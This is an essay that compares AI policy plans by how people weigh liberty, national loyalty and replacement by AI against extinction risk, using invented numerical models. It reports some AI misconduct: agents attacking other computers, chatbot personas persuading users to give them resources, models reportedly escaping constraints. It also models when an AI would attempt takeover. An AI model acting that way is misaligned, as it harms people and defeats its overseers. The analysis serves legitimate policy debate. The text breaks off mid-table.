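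The figure of one to ten people is therefore a good argument against an unregulated race, but not against every alternative to a halt. A pacing law might put more people in charge of superintelligence, for example by requiring approval from a court and a legislature. Someone who cares most about liberty could support any of the four plans, depending on where they expect power to be hardest to remove.

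### Weighing tyranny against extinction

Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt would cut the risk of extinction from 8% to 2% but raise the risk of lasting tyranny from 4% to 8%. The combined risk would fall from 12% to 10%. Leaving aside the benefits of superintelligence, someone who thinks extinction and lasting tyranny are equally bad should therefore prefer the halt.

If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and tyranny as a loss of t, the halt prevents an expected loss of 0.06 and adds one of 0.04 × t. It is worth having unless t is greater than 0.06/0.04, or 1.5. In other words, tyranny would have to be more than one and a half times as bad as extinction to make the halt a mistake. The answer changes considerably with the forecasts:

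| Extinction risk, without and with a halt | Tyranny risk, without and with a halt | The halt is worth it unless tyranny is |
|---|---|---|
| 8% and 2% | 4% and 8% | More than 1.5 times as bad as extinction |
| 8% and 2% | 4% and 5% | More than 6 times as bad |
| 8% and 6% | 4% and 8% | More than half as bad |
| 8% and 2% | 8% and 8% | The halt is better however bad tyranny is |

The third row assumes that inspectors miss most secret projects. People would then bear the full risk to liberty but get only a third of the safety. A person who thought tyranny was three-quarters as bad as extinction would switch from supporting the halt to opposing it. In the last row, the alternative to the halt is a race that carries just as much risk of tyranny.

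Tyranny is generally worse than extinction only if life under it is worse than no life at all. If extinction scores 0 and ordinary life scores 1, a t of 1.5 means life under tyranny scores −0.5. Some regimes might be that cruel, but many people have lived under dictators and found their lives worth living. A planner who treats domination as bad in itself, beyond the suffering it causes, could also put t above 1 for a milder regime.

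The halt would also limit some people's liberty even if it never led to tyranny. In the first row, someone who thinks tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction would stop supporting the halt if it made everyone's life more than about 2% worse. Restrictions on 70,000 researchers could hardly do that, because even if the researchers lost everything they valued, the average loss across 8 billion people would be less than 0.001%. But cameras around everyone's neck could easily make life 2% worse, so it matters a lot whether inspectors have to watch data centers or people.

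### Intrusions that are wrong at any odds

Some people would reject this calculation. They may believe that governments must never jail people they know to be innocent, or punish a scientist for teaching an idea, even if doing so would reduce the risk of extinction by another percentage point.

They could still support parts of the treaty. On a rights-based view, nobody is entitled to endanger everyone else without their consent, so stopping a dangerous training run doesn't necessarily violate the developer's rights. Searching the home of someone who has done nothing suspicious is harder to justify. A person with these beliefs might accept limits on training and inspections of data centers but reject polygraphs, a ban on teaching, and airstrikes that could kill civilians.

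Suppose removing those measures raised the risk of extinction under the halt from 2% to 4%. A planner who weighs liberty against safety would ask whether the extra freedom was worth two percentage points of added risk. Someone who thinks the measures are always wrong would remove them however much the risk rose.

Many people are probably somewhere in between. Bostrom presumes that even those who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the destruction of whole regions. One way to test where someone stands is to ask whether they would accept the airstrikes if the risk without a halt were 80% rather than 8%. Someone who switches to yes was already weighing liberty against the risk, though they may have given liberty a very high weight.

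### What evidence would narrow the dispute

How intrusive inspections need to be is mainly a technical question. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as possible now, but says they take a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Seven of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares include on-site inspectors, and five include tamper-proof cameras.

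Researchers are looking for verification methods that reveal less. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current supplied to a chip to check the owner's account of what the chip is doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data center and the outside world, so that inspectors would not need equipment on every chip. If such methods worked against a government determined to cheat, a halt would require fewer inspectors and expose fewer secrets. If they failed, governments might have to choose between closer surveillance and switching chips off.

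Governments could test some of these methods without agreeing to a halt. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls as a trial. It rates on-site inspections as invasive, remote video inspections as relatively invasive only during setup, and audits of sellers' checks on their customers as not invasive. A trial could show how often each method misses a hidden chip and how much private information it reveals.

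Better measurements of algorithmic progress would also help. Inspectors might have decades before they need to monitor small computers if algorithms improve threefold each year, but only a few years if they improve sixtyfold. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that monitoring based on how much computing a powerful model uses will become easier to evade as models grow more efficient, so a method that passes a test today would need retesting.

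The risk of tyranny is harder to measure. Historians could count how often inspection agencies and emergency laws outgrew their original purpose, and how often courts or voters reversed the change. These counts would improve estimates of ordinary abuse but would help much less in estimating the chance of a regime that nobody could remove, because no government has yet had the tools to make itself permanent.

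## Loyalty to one's country and loyalty to humanity

Fear of tyranny is one reason to care who builds superintelligence first, and loyalty is another. An American planner may want the United States to win because Americans would then be richer, safer and freer, and a Chinese planner may want the same for China. Someone who gives every person equal weight would ask only which outcome is best for humanity.

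### Partiality and cosmopolitanism

Cosmopolitans believe that all human beings belong, or could belong, to a single community that people should cultivate, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002). Kok-Chor Tan's *Cosmopolitan Impartiality and Patriotic Partiality* (2005) describes moral cosmopolitanism as the view that individuals deserve equal consideration whatever their nationality. A stronger version holds that the principles for distributing wealth also apply worldwide, so nobody deserves more for having been born in a rich country.

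Most people think they owe more to their compatriots than to foreigners. Cosmopolitans often reply that nationality is morally arbitrary, since nobody chooses where to be born. The political philosopher David Miller objects in *On Nationality and Global Equality* (2011) that this assumes what cosmopolitans need to prove. He thinks belonging to a nation can itself create obligations. Other defenders of partiality point out that fellow citizens pay for the same public services, obey the same laws, and suffer together if their government abuses its power.

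In *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* (1988), Robert Goodin takes a position between the two. He argues that special duties assign general duties to particular people. Everyone on a beach has some duty to help a drowning swimmer, but rescues go better if one person is the lifeguard. Likewise, states look after their own citizens because somebody has to protect each person. On this view, general considerations can override the duty to compatriots, just as a lifeguard should not ignore someone drowning a few meters outside the marked area. Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Ethics of Identity* (2005) defends a "rooted cosmopolitanism", which tries to give weight to both local ties and what people owe everyone.

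Defenders of partiality usually believe in favoring compatriots when giving help, but accept that the duty not to kill or injure people protects foreigners equally. Governments must even treat foreigners more carefully in some ways. For example, they may draft their own citizens into the army, but not the citizens of other countries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes between concentrating on one's own city in ancient Greece and mistreating outsiders.

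This matters because building superintelligence puts foreigners in danger. A government that gives new medicines to its own citizens first withholds help from others, but it needs a much stronger justification to raise everyone's risk of extinction so that its citizens can have those medicines. The argument from shared institutions also gives weaker support to partiality here. If people owe each other more because the same government's decisions can ruin them all, then a race between two governments to build superintelligence puts the whole world in that position.

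### A race with the probabilities fixed

A patriot has a further reason for caution, which is that extinction would kill compatriots too. In an invented example, racing raises a country's chance of leading from 50% to 80% if humanity survives, but also raises the risk of extinction from 8% to 15%:

| | Extinction | Own side leads | Rival leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8% | 46% | 46% |
| Race | 15% | 68% | 17% |

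Let life as it is now count as 0, victory for one's own side as 1, victory for the rival as r, and extinction as −e. Racing adds 22 percentage points to the chance of winning, removes 29 points from the chance that the rival wins, and adds 7 points to the risk of extinction. It is therefore worthwhile only if

0.22 − 0.29r > 0.07e.

| How good or bad a rival victory would be | When racing is worthwhile |
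|---|---|
| As good as winning (r = 1) | Never |
| No better or worse than life now (r = 0) | If e is below 3.1 |
| As bad as winning is good (r = −1) | If e is below 7.3 |
| As bad as extinction (r = −e) | Always |

Someone who cares only about Americans, but thinks they would do equally well whoever won, should never race. Racing would gain Americans nothing and add 7 percentage points to each one's risk of death, an expected loss of about 24 million lives. National loyalty therefore justifies racing into a shared risk only if the planner also believes that a rival's victory would be much worse than their own.

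The formula's two unknowns reduce to one, the value of a rival victory on a scale where extinction scores 0 and winning scores 100. Racing is worthwhile when a rival victory scores below about 76. A planner who, out of concern for future generations, thinks extinction is a hundred times as bad as winning is good would give 99 to a rival victory that left life as it is now, and so would not race. For that planner, a rival victory would score below 76 only if it ruined a large part of humanity's future, perhaps through lasting tyranny.

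### When loyalty changes the answer

Loyalty can still matter because it determines whose losses from a rival's victory count. Suppose an American victory scores 100 for everyone. A Chinese victory would score only 50 for Americans, because China would take most of the wealth and influence, but people elsewhere would on average do equally well under either winner. A planner who counted only Americans would race, while one who counted everyone equally would score the Chinese victory at 98, since Americans are about 4% of humanity, and hold back.

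Many people's loyalties lie between these extremes. In this example, racing would be worthwhile only if they gave each American more than 22 times as much weight as each foreigner. Someone could believe governments should put their own citizens first and still think 22 times is far too much.

Loyalty matters much less if China would impose a tyranny on the whole world. A Chinese victory might then score 30 for Americans and everyone else alike, so the patriot and the cosmopolitan would both race. If a Chinese victory instead scored 90 for everyone, both would hold back.

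### How bad would the rival's victory be?

How someone scores a rival's victory depends partly on what they expect the rival to do. A Chinese government with superintelligence might rule other countries directly, demand obedience only on matters it cared about, or leave them mostly alone. Its present conduct is some evidence, but no government has ever had that much power over others. The score also depends on values, because people who agree on what China would do can disagree about how much self-rule matters. One person might find a rich and peaceful life under foreign rule nearly as good as freedom, while another might find it degrading.

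Suppose a rival that left other countries alone would score 95 for them. Whether racing is worthwhile then depends on both the chance of tyranny and how bad life under it would be:

| Chance that a victorious rival imposes a tyranny | Racing is worthwhile if life under the tyranny scores |
|---|---|
| 10% | Below −96 |
| 30% | Below 31 |
| 60% | Below 63 |

If the chance is 10%, only someone who thinks tyranny is far worse than extinction should race. If it is 60%, someone who thinks life under tyranny would be half as good as winning should race too. People who argue about whether a Chinese victory would be "unacceptable" could therefore be disagreeing about how high the chance is, or about the value of freedom.

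The calculation also assumes that winning scores 100. A race could put superintelligence in the hands of a few Americans whom nobody could remove. The more likely a planner thinks this is, the smaller the gap between the two victories and the weaker the case for racing.

### How Washington and Beijing describe the risk

American officials have mostly described AI as a contest between nations. In their introduction to the July 2025 AI Action Plan, Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that "the AI race is America's to win" and promised results for the American people. Trump wrote in the same document that AI breakthroughs could reshape the global balance of power, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

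Safety became more prominent in 2026, but the administration still treated it largely as a matter for American companies. On September 29, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact with four layers of checks, including outside evaluations and supervision by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The Accord could make everyone safer if the companies kept to it, but no other country is a party to it.

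Trump has also made some agreements with China. A few days before the Accord, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and the hotline for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would count.

At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. According to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he then opposed any form of "robust regulation". In Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report (2026), he opposed "globalist" regulation instead. The difference matters because someone could oppose international control of AI but support strict national rules. Either way, he said he would not allow anyone to control or stifle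 the technology.

Chinese official texts more often refer to humanity as a whole. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said at the meeting that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

Three days earlier, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, had published a much starker warning in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), or "How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance", an essay signed Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with what people expect, possibly threatening human survival. Qing Yuan argues that such risks cross borders quickly and no country can manage them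 alone, and also opposes putting one's own national security above that of others. Qiushi's website repeated the warning about human survival on November 27 in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

This is close to a cosmopolitan argument in principle, but Qing Yuan's proposals are much more modest than the warning. Countries would first build trust through practical projects on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Each would keep the right to choose its own way of governing AI, within shared safety limits. Cooperation on these subjects might eventually make a deal on superintelligence easier, but it would do little to prevent extinction if that were only a few years away.

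Official language is also weak evidence of what either government values, because each describes the problem in a way that suits its position. The United States is ahead and wants to stay there. China is behind, and Qing Yuan complains about unilateral export controls, which slow Chinese companies. A government that cared only about its own citizens could still appeal to humanity if that helped end the controls. A concession that weakened a government's own position would be better evidence, such as China letting foreign inspectors into its largest data centers or the United States giving up part of its lead.

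### Countries outside the race

For a country that expects the same treatment from either winner, the race in the example has no benefits and lowers the chance of survival from 92% to 85%. Bostrom and colleagues describe a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk, even though neither she nor her government has any say in it.

They argue that fairness requires giving her a reasonable share of the benefits if things turn out well. Under their Risk Compensation Principle, policymakers would consider compensating people for being exposed to the danger, because anyone it kills can't be compensated afterward. To make up for the extra risk in the example, the future after a race would have to be about 8% better for her than the future without one, counting extinction as zero. Compensating her might cost the winner little. Bostrom and colleagues calculate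 that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, about 5% of its output could give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year.

But promising her future income is not the same as getting her consent, and she would have no way to enforce the promise. Many governments would probably also want a say in how much risk the leading countries take. Qing Yuan writes that developing countries struggle to get real seats in negotiations over AI, and cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries hold 87% of large models and 91% of AI venture capital. China helped set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026, partly in response to such complaints. A seat there might give smaller countries more influence over common standards but would not let them stop either superpower from building superintelligence.

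The contest also limits what these countries can do. In November the United States moved to restrict several of them from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). A data center owner in one of these countries could lose customers for the sake of an American lead that might not benefit anyone there.

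Countries outside the race may want different things. One that feared Chinese domination might prefer that the United States race rather than accept an even chance of a Chinese victory, while one that feared the United States might hope China would catch up. That these countries have no say is an objection to both superpowers' plans, but it doesn't establish which plan they would choose.

### Can a state afford to be cosmopolitan?

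Realists in international relations would say that governments cannot choose plans this way. *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, argues that great powers try to become as strong as possible because no higher authority protects states from one another and no state can be sure of the others' intentions. On this view, a state that held back for humanity's sake would give the advantage to a less scrupulous rival. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied similar reasoning to AI in November, when he said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

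The example can be extended to test this argument. Suppose that if both sides race, each again has an even chance of leading, but the risk of extinction rises to 22%. If each side gives the other's victory a score of 50, the expected scores for either side are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Own side holds back | 69 | 51 |
| Own side races | 77 | 59 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each scores 59, although each would have scored 69 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it supports the realist's claim that holding back alone can be a mistake.

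The realist argument still depends on how bad it would be to lose. With these figures, racing is worthwhile only if a rival victory scores below 76, whether or not the rival is already racing. A government that scored a rival victory at 90 should hold back even if its rival did not, because the added danger would outweigh the benefit.

Governments can escape the race without becoming cosmopolitan. Two entirely selfish states would both prefer 69 to 59, so both have reason to sign an agreement if each can check that the other is keeping it. Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend anything that would be bad for everyone if everyone did it, such as two rivals putting more effort into attacking each other. In this example, that test rules out advice to race but allows advice to seek a verified agreement.

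Trump and Xi have agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI, and Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect this. The agreement shows that rivals can agree on a common danger, but neither country had to give up any lead it had, so it is weak evidence of whether they would accept a slowdown.

Sharing the benefits might also help. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a kind of insurance, in which whoever builds superintelligence gives part of the gains to everyone else. If the loser could count on a future that scored 80, neither side would have reason to race. A realist would ask who could make the winner pay once it had superintelligence, and money would not compensate people who mainly feared losing their freedom. The two sides could reduce the enforcement problem by building superintelligence jointly, so that neither had to rely on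 the other's promise.

The realist case also weakens as racing becomes more dangerous. If racing alone raised the risk of extinction to 42.5%, an 80% chance of leading if humanity survived would mean a 46% chance of winning overall, the same as if neither side raced. A government that cared only about its own citizens should then race only if it thought defeat would be worse for them than extinction.

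## Whether replacement by AI would be a loss

Cosmopolitans refuse to favor people because of where they were born. Some people go further and refuse to favor humans over AI, so they do not automatically regard an AI takeover as a disaster.

AI succession need not kill anyone. People could deliberately hand power to AI and live on in comfort, merge with it, or have fewer and fewer children until they died out. AI could also seize power and exterminate them. Someone can welcome a peaceful handover and still be horrified by a violent one.

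### Succession as the next stage

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described a future in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He thought machine minds might develop much as animal minds had. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates and expected a thousandfold increase in computing power to make reptile-like machines possible.

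When an interviewer suggested that intelligent machines would bring about our demise, Moravec said he didn't consider it a demise. According to Elon University, he said robots would be "a continuation of us" and would not mean our extinction, just as a new generation of children does not mean the extinction of adults.

But children usually resemble their parents and do not normally kill them to make room for themselves. Moravec's optimism depends partly on his forecast, in *Robot* (1999), that intelligent machines would share our goals and values. Alignment researchers do not yet know how to ensure this.

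Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025, also regards AI as humanity's offspring. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by AI, is inevitable. His reasons were that humanity has no common view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time.

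Sutton encourages people to feel proud of creating AI that could replace them. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust, stars, life and designed beings. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, but people could understand and improve the minds they design. He also thinks humanity's record is poor, which makes him more open to change. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he called for embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

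His four reasons are forecasts, and even if they are right, they do not show that succession would be good. Everyone will die eventually, but that is not a reason to kill anyone now. Patel accepted all four but still wanted to know what kind of change was coming. He pointed out that a Russian who was unhappy with the tsar had reason to ask what the revolutionaries planned before joining them.

Sutton's view of a violent takeover is less clear. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* (2025) quotes an essay whose author asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. He replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". Yet he told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, a principle that would make extermination wrong no matter what replaced humanity.

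### Only worthy successors

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, would accept replacement only by what he calls a worthy successor. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he organized on the idea in New York in September 2025. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch carrying it. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and create kinds of experience and moral value that humans cannot imagine.

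The astronomer Martin Rees expressed a similar view on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, in the episode "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". In his view, wasting the chance to start a far more diverse future would be a greater tragedy than losing our species.

A successor could also be a whole society. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, Faggella's interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the successor is a wiser civilization that uses AI. That civilization could still include humans, though perhaps not humans much like those alive today.

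An essay published by Forethought, a research organization, favors handing important decisions to AIs that reflect on their values and are willing to change them. It argues that such AIs would decide much better than people on a range of subjects, and that if AI instead locked in something close to current human values, the world would probably miss out on almost all possible value. Humans might survive and prosper after such a handover, but they would no longer decide the most important questions.

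### Keeping humanity, or sharing the future

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humanity as a whole has absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve it from extinction. They would consider a successor only if something like climate change or an incurable virus were about to wipe humanity out. They think humanity has this value because humans are sentient, conscious and rational. But AIs might have all these qualities too, so a defender of humanity needs another reason to prefer humans.

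Some people think replacement by AI would be a loss simply because AI isn't human. An essay in Berfrois says the most neglected goal for the long-term future is "simply making sure that humanity remains human". It objects to tampering with brains and genes as well as to the worst excesses of AI. Vox replies that humans have always changed, and that even farming altered the shape of our jaws. This is a good objection to keeping humanity exactly as it is, but humans can change a great deal without handing the world over to AI.

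On a more liberal view, humans and AIs could share the future. Each would have a secure part of it, neither could kill or rule the other, and people could enhance themselves or stay as they are. By analogy, someone might be delighted by an extraordinary artificial forest, yet object to cutting down every natural forest to make room for more artificial ones. Sutton partly supports this view, saying that AI politics should rely on decentralized cooperation and avoid central control based on fear.

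Sharing the future with AIs might also make a takeover less likely. Suppose an AI scores a successful takeover as 1 and a failed one as 0. If it scores life in a world run by humans at 0.05, a takeover attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 5%. If people give the AI a secure share of the future that it scores at 0.5, the chance would have to be above 50%. An AI that could get 99% of what it wanted from a small share would have little reason to attempt a takeover.

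An AI that was almost certain to win a conflict with humans would gain by taking everything, unless it was easily satisfied, cared about people, or cared about keeping promises. It would also have to trust humans to honor a deal to share. Such a deal is therefore most useful as a safeguard while both sides still have something to fear from a conflict. After that, whether the AI shares depends on its values.

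### How the value of successors changes the acceptable risk

Suppose a good future led by humans is worth 1, life as it is now is worth 0.8, and a future run by AI successors is worth s. A future with nothing of value in it scores 0. If the chance of an AI takeover is p, building superintelligence is worth (1 − p) + p × s. This is at least as good as life now when

p ≤ 0.2/(1 − s).

| Value of a future run by AI (s) | Highest acceptable takeover risk |
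|---|---|
| −1 (full of suffering) | 10% |
| 0 (worth nothing) | 20% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 67% |
| 0.8 or more | Any risk |

A planner who sets s at 0.8 considers even a certain takeover no worse than life as it is, but would still prefer a good future led by humans and so has some reason to care about alignment. Only a planner who sets s above 1 would hope for the takeover.

The answer also depends on how good life is now. If life now is worth q, the highest acceptable risk is (1 − q)/(1 − s). Someone who shares Sutton's low opinion of the present might put q at 0.5. If s is also 0.5, that person would accept any risk, while someone who put q at 0.95 would accept at most 10%.

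### Is it a bias to prefer humans?

In 2015 the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for not wanting digital minds to take over, according to Vox. The charge is that favoring one's own species is like favoring one's own race. On this view, if pain, friendship and understanding matter, they should matter equally in a mind made of silicon.

AIs might even matter more than humans. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Eric Schwitzgebel considers which moral theories would imply this. If pleasure is what matters morally, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a human could deserve much more weight. If moral standing depends on rational capacities, vastly more rational beings might stand above us as we are sometimes thought to stand above dogs.

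Aaronson has some sympathy for the charge. Bullies tormented him at school, and he sees something similar in fearing an alien for its intelligence and wanting to restrain it before it has hurt anyone. He writes that if humanity ends up in a desperate war with such an alien, he doesn't yet know which side he will be on, and he would at least like to hear the alien's case. He calls this an emotional answer and admits that differences in intelligence between people are tiny compared with the gap between people and the alien he imagines.

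One reply is that it is acceptable for people to favor what they are attached to. Parents can love their own child most without believing that the child is worth more than other children. Vox similarly argues that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves. An AI could say the same about AIs, so neither argument shows that the universe would be worse off without humans, but both give humans a reason to refuse to be replaced.

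Favoring humans, like loyalty to a country, has limits. It might justify keeping political power in human hands, but not torturing conscious AIs for fun. Yet even if AIs deserve equal consideration, that would not entitle them to kill eight billion people, any more than racial equality entitles one race to exterminate another. The charge that favoring humans is a bias is therefore a much better argument for protecting AIs than for replacing humans.

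### Would the successors be conscious?

Most people who find succession acceptable would consider it a catastrophe if the AIs were not conscious. Suppose a planner thinks a civilization of conscious AIs would be worth 0.9 and an unconscious one would be worth nothing. If the successors have a 50% chance of being conscious, the expected value of succession, s, is 0.45, and the planner should accept a takeover risk of up to 36%. To accept a takeover risk of 100%, the planner would need to be at least 89% sure that the successors would be conscious.

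Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI is conscious, and what AIs say about themselves is poor evidence. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* notes that AI personas that claim to be conscious can win people's affection and protection, which helps those personas spread, while companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious. Kulveit says some versions of ChatGPT-4o persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, though they may not have made much progress in philosophy. A more capable AI might convince nearly everyone that it was a worthy successor whether or not it was.

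If people got this wrong, they might never be able to correct the mistake. Anyone who accepts Faggella's condition therefore has a strong reason to delay a handover until the science of consciousness is much better.

### Does intelligence bring good values?

According to the orthogonality thesis, an AI can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. A superintelligence could understand moral philosophy better than any human and still have making paperclips as its only goal. Aaronson accepts that this is possible but thinks it would take some effort to separate great intelligence from decent goals so completely. He jokingly calls his alternative the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

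His main evidence is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, for instance by helping to end slavery. He also regards the Second World War as a civilization-scale test. He argues that the Allies won partly because their better values attracted many of the best scientists, while most academics who became Nazis were mediocre.

This evidence comes entirely from humans, who are born with some capacity for sympathy. Education may have extended that sympathy to more people, but it may not be able to create sympathy in a mind that has none. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against relying on intelligence, since OpenAI's agents were clever enough to attack other people's computers and did so. Aaronson's better point is that future AIs may not pursue a single goal. If wisdom was one of their goals, he thinks it might stop them from killing everyone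 to make paperclips.

But good intentions might not be enough. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, meaning that a superintelligence with slightly wrong values might create a future with almost nothing that people care about. An AI that wanted people to be happy but misunderstood happiness might fill the world with something that matched its definition and that no person would want.

How fragile value is depends partly on how hard the AI pursues its goals. An AI with a slightly mistaken idea of honesty might behave much like an honest person in everyday life, but go badly wrong only when it had enough power to push that idea to extremes. The same could be true of people, whose values also differ. If value is fragile, someone might be disappointed by a future that other humans designed. If these differences lowered the value of a human-led future from 1 to 0.9, the highest acceptable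 takeover risk with s at 0.5 would fall from 40% to 25%.

Forethought's essay starts from a similar premise but reaches a different conclusion. If getting values slightly wrong could lose nearly everything, then locking in today's human values might be a mistake, and an AI able to improve on them would be a better guide. Forethought acknowledges that the AI's moral discoveries might seem strange and bad to us. Whether that would be a loss depends on whether there are moral truths to discover or a good future is simply one that humans would endorse.

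### An heir that killed its parents

An AI that took power by killing everyone might later found a civilization full of happy, conscious beings. Many people today live good lives in countries that conquerors founded, so a violent beginning would not make everything afterward worthless.

The deaths would still count, so if the later civilization were worth 0.9 but the killing subtracted 0.6, s would be only 0.3, and the highest acceptable risk would be 29%. A planner who believed that nobody may accept mass killing for the sake of a better population would refuse to make this subtraction.

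The killing would also be evidence that the superintelligence had bad values. Suppose half of all possible superintelligences have good values and would build a civilization worth 0.9, while the rest would build something worthless. If 10% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones would seize power by force, good ones would carry out only one in ten forcible takeovers. Without counting the deaths, the expected value of s after such a takeover would be 0.09 instead of 0.45, and the highest acceptable risk would drop from 36% to 22%.

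Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that intelligence brings good values should be less than 50% confident that AIs that took over violently would be worthy successors, because the AIs most likely to kill people are the least likely to be worthy.

### Why the idea appeals

Kulveit considers successionism "both false and dangerous", but most of his essay is about why it spreads. People who build AI often know the arguments that it could destroy humanity. They also want to think of themselves as good and may grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete. An ideology that describes replacement as heroic or inevitable relieves this discomfort. It can draw on existing ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the struggle against racism, and faith in progress.

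A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that many people become successionists by reasoning carefully about value and consciousness. A similar memetic explanation could be used to dismiss fear of AI, for example as the thrill of having a terrible secret. Kulveit replied that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he means, and that people with some skill in philosophy see clear mistakes in the arguments for them.

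The commenter is right that a convenient belief can still be true. Kulveit's explanation gives builders a reason to check their reasoning, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. He makes better arguments in an appendix, where he accepts that some future version of humanity might reasonably choose a handover, but objects to using this to defend the kinds of succession likely to happen soon. People could first become much wiser, individually and together, and then decide. He also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only through force or trickery.

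A successionist could reply that universal agreement will never come, and that the change Sutton describes is voluntary and so does not require force. But it would also have to be voluntary for the billions of people who did not build the AI.

### How many people hold these views?

No published survey seems to have measured how many AI researchers or members of the public would accept succession. People online sometimes put the share of AI developers at 5–10%, but this figure seems to be based on impressions. At his symposium, Faggella told a former congressman who wanted AI to remain a tool that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. But Vox reports that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. A researcher from a major AI company said he would be fine with humans not surviving, because AI had learned from human writing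 and the human spirit would live on.

Some of this talk may be bravado. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarizing a June 2026 interview with the writer Jasmine Sun, reports that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label and that sounding disruptive earns respect. Researchers could run an anonymous survey with separate questions about peaceful and violent succession, and about conscious and unconscious successors.

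A small minority who favor succession would matter more inside AI companies than in a referendum, where 5% of voters would hardly affect the result. As Sun argues, very few people can build frontier AI, and their personal beliefs may influence decisions for everyone. Suppose five companies could each release a dangerous superintelligence, and each leader independently had a 5% chance of welcoming a takeover. The chance that at least one leader would welcome it would be 23%. Boards, employees or governments might be able to stop that leader, but only if they knew about the danger and had the power to act.

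### What this means for the plans

The best-known halt, race, pacing and diffusion plans all aim to avoid an AI takeover, so this question does little to explain why they differ. It matters more for how much delay a person will accept. Let a future without takeover be worth 1 and a future after takeover be worth s. Suppose waiting would reduce the risk of takeover from 20% to 5% but lose benefits worth 0.05. The lower risk is worth 0.15 × (1 − s), so waiting is worthwhile if s is below two-thirds. Someone who puts s at 0 gains three times as much as they lose by waiting, while someone who puts it at 0.9 should build now.

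A high s also weakens the case for a national race. If AI is likely to take over no matter who builds it, and its civilization would be nearly as good as ours, it matters much less whether the first developer is American or Chinese. Sutton's dislike of central control fits best with a diffusion plan, though Narayanan and Kapoor support diffusion because they expect people to stay in charge.

People who would accept replacement only by a worthy successor could reasonably support a long halt to AI development or strict limits on its pace. They need time to learn what AIs value and whether they are conscious, and a rushed takeover might destroy what these people want to pass on. Until researchers can answer those questions, these people want much the same safety measures as people who never want to be replaced.

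## How much of the gap values explain when beliefs are held fixed

People's views on AI succession, liberty and future generations affect how good or bad they think each outcome would be, and therefore which plan they support. One way to see how much this matters is to build a small model, change the values while keeping the forecasts the same, and then do the reverse.

### Three plans, one set of forecasts

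Let life as it is now score 0 and a good future with superintelligence score 1. Extinction scores −e and lasting tyranny −t, where e and t depend on the planner's values. A planner who gives great weight to future generations has a high e, one who thinks AI successors could build a good civilization has a lower e, and one who cares most about liberty has a high t.

Suppose everyone accepts these invented forecasts:

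| Plan | Extinction | Lasting tyranny | Good AI future | Life stays as it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
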